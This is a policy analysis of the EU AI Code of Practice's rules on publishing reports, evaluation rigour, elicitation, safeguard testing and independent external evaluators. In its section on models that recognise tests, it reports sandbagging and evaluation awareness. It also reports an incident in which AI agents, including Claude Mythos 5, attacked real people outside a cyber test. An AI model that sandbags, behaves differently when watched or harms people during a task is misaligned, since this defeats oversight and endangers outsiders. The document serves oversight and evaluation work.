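The public gets far less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company may therefore not have to publish anything, and when it does, it only has to publish as much as is necessary for that purpose. The Measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first.

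The Measure is probably best read as requiring a company to publish whenever outsiders could realistically help to find or reduce a risk. Recital (i) calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, and publication probably serves both. Outside researchers may know of an attack that the company overlooked, and businesses that build on the model need to know which safeguards they can rely on. The wording still leaves a company plenty of room to disagree. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full documents, although that argument would apply to almost every model and leave the Measure with hardly any effect.

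When a company publishes a summary of a Model Report, it must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. It can leave out the random samples, the detailed scores and the conditions under which its justification would fail. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model, or a summary of its Framework if all its models are similarly safe or safer.

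METR lists "Reduced public transparency requirements" in its template's changelog as one of the differences between the March 2025 draft and the final Code. METR's hypothetical developer promises to publish summaries whether or not this is necessary, which goes further than the final Code requires.

Californian law is much firmer about frameworks. The state's SB 53 law requires every large developer to publish its framework on its website (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

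Many companies also published such policies before the EU could enforce its rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Measure 10.2 therefore matters most for Model Reports. Anyone can read how a leading company says it will judge its models, but the full argument for releasing a particular model may be available only to the company and the AI Office.

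## What standard must the model evaluations meet?

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and Appendix 3 sets out what this involves. The same rules apply whether the company's own staff or independent external evaluators run the tests. The rules cover the full risk assessment but not the quick tests at trigger points.

Companies may choose their methods. The examples in Measure 3.2 include question sets, practical tasks, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Part of the testing must also be open-ended, with testers exploring the model without a fixed list of tasks, since such a list can only cover abilities that somebody thought of in advance.

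### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues define as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test conditions and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. One way to check a multiple-choice test is to reword the questions, shuffle the answers and run it again. If a model scores 70% on the first version and 55% on the second, the score partly reflects the wording or answer order. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which such changes substantially altered results. It also cites a set of science questions that gave noisy scores over ten runs with identical wording. The Code's glossary suggests using large enough samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out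 of the training data, since a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability.

External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download. Meta tested how readily it complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). An evaluator could check for this by fine-tuning a copy in the same way and repeating the test. If the modified copy complies far more often, the original score is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the model.

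External validity is particularly hard to achieve in tests for harmful manipulation. A study might measure how far one message changes the opinions of paid volunteers, but a real campaign could involve weeks of conversation with people who don't know they are talking to a machine. CADE reported that the Signatory Taskforce discussed tying manipulation tests to realistic scenarios at its third meeting, in March 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release. This information comes too late for the release decision, but it can show that the earlier tests were unrealistic, which may be a reason to update the Model Report.

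An evaluation is reproducible if others can repeat it with the same data, code and conditions and get consistent results. A second team can check this by repeating the evaluation. The two teams' scores will rarely be identical, because a model's answers can vary even at its least random setting, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the code version and every setting, since nobody may be able to interpret or repeat the test later without them.

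Paskov and colleagues proposed the same three qualities in November 2024, in a paper aimed partly at the people drafting the Code. They also proposed a fourth quality that the Code does not require, portability, which means different institutions can easily run the same evaluation on their own systems.

In May 2025, two months before the final Code, the research organisation RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which collects practices that may promote the three qualities. The suggestions deal mainly with benchmarks and human uplift studies, and are arranged by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Many come from fields such as psychology, economics and biology, which have much more experience with experiments on people. The Code doesn't mention the suggestions, so companies are free to ignore them, but NAAIMES recommends them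 to evaluators planning uplift studies.

### Bringing out the model's full abilities

A model may fail a test it is able to pass because it lacks a tool, runs out of time, misunderstands the instructions or refuses to answer. Elicitation means removing such obstacles, and Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques for it. Evaluators can write better prompts, allow more computing power for each answer, train the model further, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps.

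Even repeating a task can greatly raise a model's chance of success. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Some companies already report success rates over several attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with Appendix 3.2, and notes that Anthropic gave five-attempt results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

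Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum levels of elicitation:

- **Relevant misusers:** evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios.
- **Expected use:** evaluators must match the tools and software that people are likely to use with the model. The company must also consider how similar models are used, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own.

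For example, a company that plans to sell its model as a coding assistant with access to a computer can't test it only in a chat window. If one of its scenarios involves a professional criminal group, testing the model with a prompt that an employee wrote in an afternoon is unlikely to be enough.

The company writes these scenarios itself, so it has some influence over the first minimum. If the scenarios involve only amateurs, the company could try to justify weaker elicitation. But meeting both minimums isn't enough, because the techniques must also be state of the art.

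Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on particular tasks, the score may exaggerate the model's general ability. NAAIMES therefore recommends using separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for scoring, with a handful set aside for early experiments.

Giving a model the tools a real attacker would have can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people outside the test, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, introduced real-time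 monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. Simulating the internet would protect outsiders, but the simulation might be less realistic and give the model more clues that it is being tested.

### A worked example with 50 hacking tasks

A hypothetical company's Framework puts a model in the higher cyber tier if it can solve at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. The company has 120 such tasks for tuning and another 50 for the final score. With a simple prompt and no tools, the model solves 19 of the 50, or 38%.

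If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the tasks the tier covers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. Here it is 13 percentage points.

The team then reads the logs of the tuning tasks and finds that the model often ran out of time or refused. It gives the model hacking tools and more time, and switches to a version without refusals. The model now solves 29 of the 50 final tasks:

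| Set-up | Tasks solved | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no tools | 19 of 50 | 38% | 25–51% |
| Hacking tools, more time, no refusals | 29 of 50 | 58% | 44–72% |

If the company only compares each score with the 50% line, the model is below the tier in the first test and above it in the second, even though its abilities are the same.

In addition to this comparison, Measure 4.1 requires the company to apply a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessment, including the possibility of poor elicitation. The company could, for instance, treat the tier as reached whenever the upper end of the range is at least 50%. Under this rule, the model would stay below the tier only if it solved 18 tasks or fewer, so even the first result would put it in the higher tier.

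A larger test would not make up for poor elicitation. If the model scored 38% on 200 tasks with the simple set-up, the range would narrow to 31–45%, and the model would appear clearly below the tier. The company would then be more confident in a misleading result, because extra tasks reduce random error but not the error caused by the missing tools and the refusals.

If the company relied on the first score without a safety margin, it would release the model with the safeguards for the lower tier. After the second test, it has to plan for the higher tier's safeguards, such as restricting advanced cyber abilities to vetted users. The company may still release the model at the higher tier, but under Measure 4.2 only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. If it adds safeguards to make the risk acceptable, it must reassess the risk with them in place.

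### Testing safeguards under attack

Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test whether their safeguards work. The more the case for release depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. The tests include attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Companies must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

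Suppose the hypothetical company adds a filter that blocks 99% of harmful hacking requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 200 requests has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would also learn from each failure. The company therefore needs to know how long the filter withstands a capable team trying to break it, and whether its staff would notice the attempts.

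The company also has to allow for new attacks, because the safety margin in Measure 4.1 must reflect the chance that people will get around the company's safeguards.

### The team, its access and its time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. It gives three alternative indications of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
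- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

A biologist with three years in a relevant laboratory and an engineer who developed a widely used test could therefore form a qualified team, even if neither has a doctorate.

The team needs adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, raw outputs and activations (the numerical states it computes while producing an answer). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Testers who can use only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. But this access makes the model easier to steal or misuse, so the company must take suitable security measures.

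The company must also provide relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The team needs enough staff, including engineers to find and fix software faults.

Finally, the team must have time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults, run them and analyse the results. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a company could probably justify less time for repeating an established test, while an uplift study that has to recruit volunteers might need several months. To allow 20 business days before a release on 5 October 2027, a company would have to give its testers access by 7 September. If training finishes too late for that, the company has to postpone the release or explain why a shorter test was adequate.

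### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation is less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. It might appear less capable than it is by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, or safer than it is by following rules that it would break elsewhere. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of such deception. Appendix 1.3 lists a model's ability to know when it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk.

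Such behaviour may also become harder to catch. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. Anthropic investigated this with tools for reading a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This gap is serious because a company that doesn't know the size or direction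 of the effect can't tell how large its safety margin should be. Anthropic partly recognises the problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

NAAIMES treats evaluation awareness as a challenge to external validity. It advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being tested, and to discuss how this may affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working on how to measure that. Evaluators could also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare the model's behaviour.

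*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends, with good reason, treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The study recreated the UK AISI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. In the simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

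### Who decides what is state of the art?

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice". Providers therefore collectively set best practice, and each of them has to exceed it, though the definitions don't specify by how much.

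Because there is no harmonised standard yet, the company first judges for itself whether its evaluations are adequate. The AI Office can ask for the reasons the company recorded under Measure 10.1 and disagree with them. If the dispute ends in a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine under Article 101 of the Act. The company has some room to defend an unusual choice, because recital (a) accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and recital (f) recognises more efficient alternatives that achieve equal or better safety.

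Paskov and colleagues wanted one of the bodies created by the Act to host a permanent group of independent researchers who would maintain evaluation standards. They argued that the standards would have to change continually, because rigid ones could hold back a young field. The Signatory Taskforce, which the companies themselves established, is no substitute for such a group.

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is the closest thing to a common standard in government testing, and it refers directly to Appendix 3. But it covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out safeguard testing, human uplift studies and tests of a model's tendencies, and it deals only partly with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).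 For now, the hypothetical company could use the guidance to defend its statistics and its use of separate tasks for tuning, but it would need other support for its choice of hacking tools and time limits.

The AI Office can at least compare providers' methods, because each Model Report must describe how the provider elicited its model's capabilities. If four providers give their models hacking tools and repeated attempts, a fifth that tests its model with a single prompt will find it hard to argue that its method is state of the art.

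## What outside evaluation is required before release, and who may do it?

Appendix 3.5 requires a Signatory to have outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to its own tests, unless an exemption applies. The Signatory chooses these evaluators and may pay them, but they must be qualified and independent of it. The Code's one-sentence definition of independence clearly rules out an evaluator that the Signatory owns, but is much less clear about one that relies on donations from the Signatory's investors.

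### The main rule

Samwald and colleagues apply all of Appendix 3 to external evaluators, so a company can't meet the requirement by having a few experts briefly try its public chatbot.

The outside tests must address "the systemic risk", in the singular. Since Signatories analyse each systemic risk separately, this most naturally means that each one needs an outside evaluation. Suppose the hypothetical company planning a release on 5 October 2027 has identified only the four specified risks. A computer security firm could test the model for cyber offence, but the company would still need outside evaluators for the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One organisation could cover all four if it had the expertise.

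The matching rule for the Model Report is looser. Under Measure 7.4, the company must justify not using outside evaluators if "no independent external evaluator was involved" in its evaluations. Read literally, this rule would not require a company that hired only the security firm to give a justification for the other three risks. This looks like a drafting oversight, and it doesn't change what Appendix 3.5 requires.

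The company may also need outside evaluation after release, when an update to the Model Report requires a new full risk assessment. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, if it added a tool for running programs on other computers, it would probably need new outside tests for cyber offence, but perhaps not for manipulation.

External evaluators are entitled to the same adequate access, information, time and computing power as internal teams, and the Code again gives 20 business days as its example of an appropriate period. The company may rely on the evaluators' own statement that they have enough staff. But the Code's security rules still apply, including background checks on contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company that starts these checks late could use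 up much of the time it meant to give its evaluators.

The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a company that kept a copy of an evaluator's 200 secret questions about growing dangerous viruses, for example, could train its model to refuse those particular questions. The model would then do better on the next test without being much safer.

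The ban is hard to apply because external tests often run on the company's own servers, and an evaluator may be unable to confirm that the company has switched off its usual logging. The ban also conflicts with the duty to put five random samples from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report. The company needs permission to keep samples from an external evaluation, so it would be sensible to settle this in the contract.

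### What the company still decides

Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum number of evaluators for tests before release, not even the "adequate number" that Measure 3.5 requires for research after release. One evaluator for each risk therefore seems to be enough, even though a second team with different tools might get a different result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, instead calls for several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which should be free to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

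Neither the company nor the evaluator has to publish the findings, so the public may never learn who tested a model.

The company does not have to follow the evaluators' advice either. Measure 7.2 only requires it to explain in the Model Report whether and how their input informed the release decision. However, it can't ignore their findings, because Measure 4.1 requires it to take into account the information from its risk analysis, which includes the external evaluations. For example, suppose the company's own team finds that the model solves 19 of 50 hacking tasks, and an outside team with better tools gets it to solve 29. The company may still argue that the model is below the 25-task tier, but it has to justify this to the AI Office in detail.

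The company also chooses the evaluator. Under Measure 7.4 it must explain this choice "based on the qualification criteria", which cover expertise, security and confidentiality but not independence. A Model Report could therefore describe an evaluator's scientific record without saying who funds it. To find out, the AI Office would have to ask, using the company's duty under Measure 10.1 to keep track of its key decisions.

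### What "independent external" means

According to the glossary, an independent external evaluator is a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be free from the Signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations. The glossary does not define the three kinds of dependence, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

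- **Financial dependence:** the evaluator needs the company's money to keep going.
- **Operational dependence:** the evaluator can't do its work without the company's staff, equipment or services.
- **Management dependence:** the company appoints or directs the people who run the evaluator.

Evaluators must also be free from the company's control. Even a wealthy, privately owned evaluator would fail this requirement if it signed a contract that let the company rewrite its conclusions.

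The definition adds that this freedom should come about "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". According to the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum a term requires, so an evaluator without a conflict of interest policy would not count as independent. The glossary doesn't explain what makes a policy suitable.

"Dependence" is narrower than "connection". An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a company has a connection to it but could easily do without the money. The AI Office may be reading the definition more strictly. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, it calls for evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", which a payment can create even if the evaluator doesn't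 depend on the money.

### Who is qualified

An evaluator must also meet three conditions to be adequately qualified:

- **Expertise:** it has significant knowledge of the risk in question, and is skilled and experienced in evaluating models.
- **Security:** it has suitable protocols for protecting information, both internally and in its dealings with others.
- **Confidentiality:** it has agreed to protect the company's commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

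The first condition is the most demanding because it requires two kinds of expertise. A virology laboratory that has never tested an AI model would fail it, and so would a software company with no biologists, but the two could probably meet it as a joint team. New evaluators also need to gain experience before a company can appoint them, for instance by testing models that are already public.

### Trying the definition on hard cases

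The Code doesn't prohibit a company from paying its evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that demand for independent assessments is growing but there is still no suitable way to fund them, because philanthropy is unpredictable and insufficient. Whether a fee makes an evaluator dependent on the company seems to be mostly a matter of its size. An evaluator with an annual income of €4 million could afford to lose a €200,000 contract, but if €2.4 million of that income came from one company, losing the contract over a critical report might put it out of business. The Code sets no threshold between these cases. A fee that the company pays only for a favourable result should rule out independence at any size, because it gives the company influence over the conclusion.

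Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. This would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, though evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, and objects that companies now select their own assessors. Who selects the evaluator matters as well as the fee, because a company that can choose among ten evaluators may pick the most lenient one without paying it extra.

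An evaluator whose money comes from the provider's investors or staff is harder to classify. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. The policy permits paid evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but Transluce had done none when it last updated the policy. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control.

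On a literal reading of the Code, such donations create no financial dependence on the Signatory, because an employee or investor is a different person from the company. The word "associates" probably doesn't cover these donors either, since in accounting it usually means businesses in which a company holds a significant stake. An evaluator could therefore get all its income from a company's largest shareholders and still fit the definition. The purpose-based reading in recital (i) would give the AI Office some grounds for rejecting that result.

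The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this kind of funding is typical of the field. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. To test independence, he uses a standard from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks most people would distrust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

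Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist, but not that a donor has ever changed a finding. He anticipates the objection that some donors have given up their stakes and some former employees have sold their shares, and responds that his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. Because the Code's definition concerns dependence and control, not public trust, this is a better argument against the definition than against the evaluators' compliance with it.

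Evaluators may also be biased in the other direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. Many people in this philanthropic movement regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival, so a critic might expect evaluators from it to exaggerate dangers. The Code's definition does not address this bias because it covers only ties to the provider.

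An evaluator whose work consists of testing unreleased models needs invitations from the few companies that have them, even if it has received no money from anyone connected with those companies. This could count as operational dependence, although that reading would disqualify nearly every specialist evaluator. A contract covering several releases would reduce the pressure on the evaluator. The Code's Measure 3.5 bans legal and technical retaliation against outsiders who test a model after release, but Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent, and neither obliges a company to invite a critical evaluator back.

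Government institutes have the strongest claim to financial independence, because taxpayers fund them. An institute such as UK AISI, which works with its foreign counterparts on common evaluation methods, should also easily show technical experience. However, it may need the company's consent to test an unreleased model. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, or prefer to keep a dangerous finding secret. The definition doesn't cover such interests unless they give the company some control over the institute.

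When a company gives a university group free computing credits, how the group uses them matters more than how much they are worth. Appendix 3.4 requires the company to provide enough computing power for the evaluation, so credits for testing the company's own model can hardly disqualify the group. But if the company also supplies the credits for all the group's other research, the group may be unable to work without them. Transluce accepts credits for evaluations and related research, provided it discloses them.

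### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office has begun to develop more detailed requirements. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office would select participants for their experience of high-quality evaluations, their record in AI governance, or both. It chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part in the online workshop on 15 July.

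At the meeting, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission reports that the proposal received positive feedback as well as questions and concerns, which the AI Office addressed there and in a written report on 21 October 2026. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

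Unlike a pass or fail, a score can reflect how closely an evaluator is tied to a company. It can distinguish an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from the company from one that gets 60%, and it could make companies' choices easier to compare. But the Code treats independence and qualification as separate requirements, so a high score on one shouldn't make up for a low score on the other. An evaluator that scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence has the same average as one that scores 6 for both, but it may not be independent enough to meet the Code's requirement. A minimum score for each requirement would avoid this problem.

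The AI Office consulted the people who know most about evaluation, but some of them may also want companies to hire them under the new requirements. Established evaluators benefit from criteria that reward long experience, and those with industry funding benefit from generous financial limits. The criteria are therefore worth examining closely, though the AI Office could hardly have written good ones without these people.

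Companies had to choose their first evaluators without the AI Office's written report, which came out more than a year after the Code and almost three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The requirements concern only evaluators that companies engage, and the call for participants excludes the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model.

The AI Office describes the involvement of external evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risks, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the Act and specified in the Code. That provision doesn't mention external evaluators, so the AI Office may mean only that the general duty to assess and mitigate these risks comes from the Act. If it means that the Act itself requires external evaluators, companies that haven't signed the Code have good grounds to object.

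### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published its own standard for evaluators, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 relies more on disclosure than the Code does. Its section 2.2 rules out organisational or financial control by the company being tested. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy, and section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts clearly. The Forum's September 2026 letter added firmer limits for evaluators who work inside companies. It says AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend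 on their findings.

The two texts treat some common situations differently:

| Situation | The Code | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The company under test controls the evaluator | Not independent | Fails section 2.2 |
| A rival company controls the evaluator | The definition does not mention rivals | No express ban, but the evaluator must disclose a rival's equity stake |
| A tester also works for the company | No specific rule, but a suitable conflict policy should cover it | The checklist includes a question about this |
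| A tester recently left the company or is discussing a job there | No specific rule, but a suitable conflict policy should cover it | No specific question, but the general duty to disclose conflicts applies |

After Bak-Coleman published his first criticism in November 2026, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the large literature on conflicts of interest, while medical journal editors cover the subject in about one page.

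Bak-Coleman's main example is the question of whether any tester "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. The question misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or may soon join it. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He also names a former OpenAI employee who worked on a METR report covering OpenAI. Scientific journals usually avoid this problem by asking about a fixed period. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before a paper's submission.

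These cases show that the checklist question is too narrow, but not that AEF-1 allows evaluators to hide such conflicts. The general duty in section 2.4 should cover a job offer. METR disclosed the job talks in the disclosures section of its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But under a general duty, evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as a conflict. Adding one line to the checklist that asks directly about the past four years and any current job talks would leave less to their judgment.

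Bak-Coleman's point about rivals is stronger. AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but does not expressly bar control by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether it has any control over the company. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. American heart associations go further when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

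The Code has the same gap. Read literally, its definition would let one AI developer act as the independent external evaluator of another, even though the evaluator might gain from a damaging result. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Code's wording doesn't clearly solve either problem. The AI Office could address most of these problems without amending the Code, because the definition already requires a "suitable" conflict of interest policy. It could state that a policy is suitable only if it covers rivals, major donors' stakes, recent employment and discussions about future jobs. Companies could still use future access to pressure evaluators, because an evaluator's policy can't oblige a company to invite it back.

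## When may a provider go without an outside evaluator?

Under Appendix 3.5, a Signatory may release a model without outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the Signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Signatory decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption and gives the AI Office its reasons in the Model Report.

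The first exemption applies to one systemic risk at a time. Samwald and colleagues define the conditions for both the earlier model and the new one "with regard to a systemic risk". A model may therefore need an outside evaluator for harmful manipulation but not for cyber offence.

### The earlier model: a safe reference

The comparison starts from an earlier model whose risk the company may treat as acceptable. Appendix 2.1 calls this a safe reference model and sets three conditions:

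- **History:** the model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment that found its systemic risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- **Visibility:** the company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- **No contrary evidence:** there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

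The Code assumes that a Signatory has enough visibility into its own models, and into another company's model if the Signatory has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Access to a public chatbot is clearly not enough. Being able to download the model gives the Signatory more access, but the developer may have kept other necessary information private.

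Published test results are a poor substitute for this access. Evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. A company that wants to use a competitor's model as its reference should therefore run the same tests on both models itself.

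The last condition prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's more dangerous one. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for similar situations, which let a provider go further because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. In July 2026, the AI Office told Signatories that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The first exemption does not support these clauses, because a safe reference model must itself pose an acceptable risk.

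### The new model: similarly safe or safer

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the new model:

- **No new scenario:** after its structured search for systemic risks, the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
- **No higher scores:** the new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light benchmark (a standard test that is quick to run), apart from a negligible margin of error.
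- **No dangerous difference:** the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

The company may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in the risk.

The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the company must run them under Measure 3.2, which includes the rules on elicitation. The state-of-the-art requirement should exclude tests that have become too easy. If both models answer 98% of the questions correctly, the new model might still be far better at harder questions.

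A company may struggle to find any suitable benchmark for harmful manipulation. The Code states that the benchmarks "must have been run", which suggests that there has to be at least one, and that a company can't argue that its new model has no higher scores because it has no scores.

The company must also apply a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the scores, the differences between the models and how much it knows about the reference model. The margin covers measurement error and missing information, but not whether the reference model is safe.

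Each comparison covers a single version of a model, so a company that gives vetted biologists a version with fewer filters can't rely on the comparison it made for the public version. Trusted access programmes like this one give selected users abilities that a company withholds from the public. GovAI found that evaluations cover these programmes less consistently than ordinary releases.

### Two models with the same scores

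The hypothetical company that released a model on 5 October 2027 had outsiders evaluate it for all four specified risks. In spring 2028 it wants to release a cheaper model, and it uses the October model as its reference for cyber offence. It runs three light benchmarks with 2,000 short tasks each:

| Benchmark | October model (reference) | Cheaper model | Cheaper model with a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
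| Finding flaws in software | 62% | 58% | 58% |
| Writing attack code | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Questions about breaking into networks | 71% | 66% | 66% |

The cheaper model scores four or five points lower on every benchmark. The random error in each difference is about three points at 95% confidence, so the gaps are probably real. With only 100 tasks per benchmark, the error would be about 14 points, and the company would need a much larger gap to be confident.

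The cheaper model has the same tools and filters as the October model, and the company foresees no new scenario. The model meets all three conditions, so the company can release it without an outside evaluation for cyber offence.

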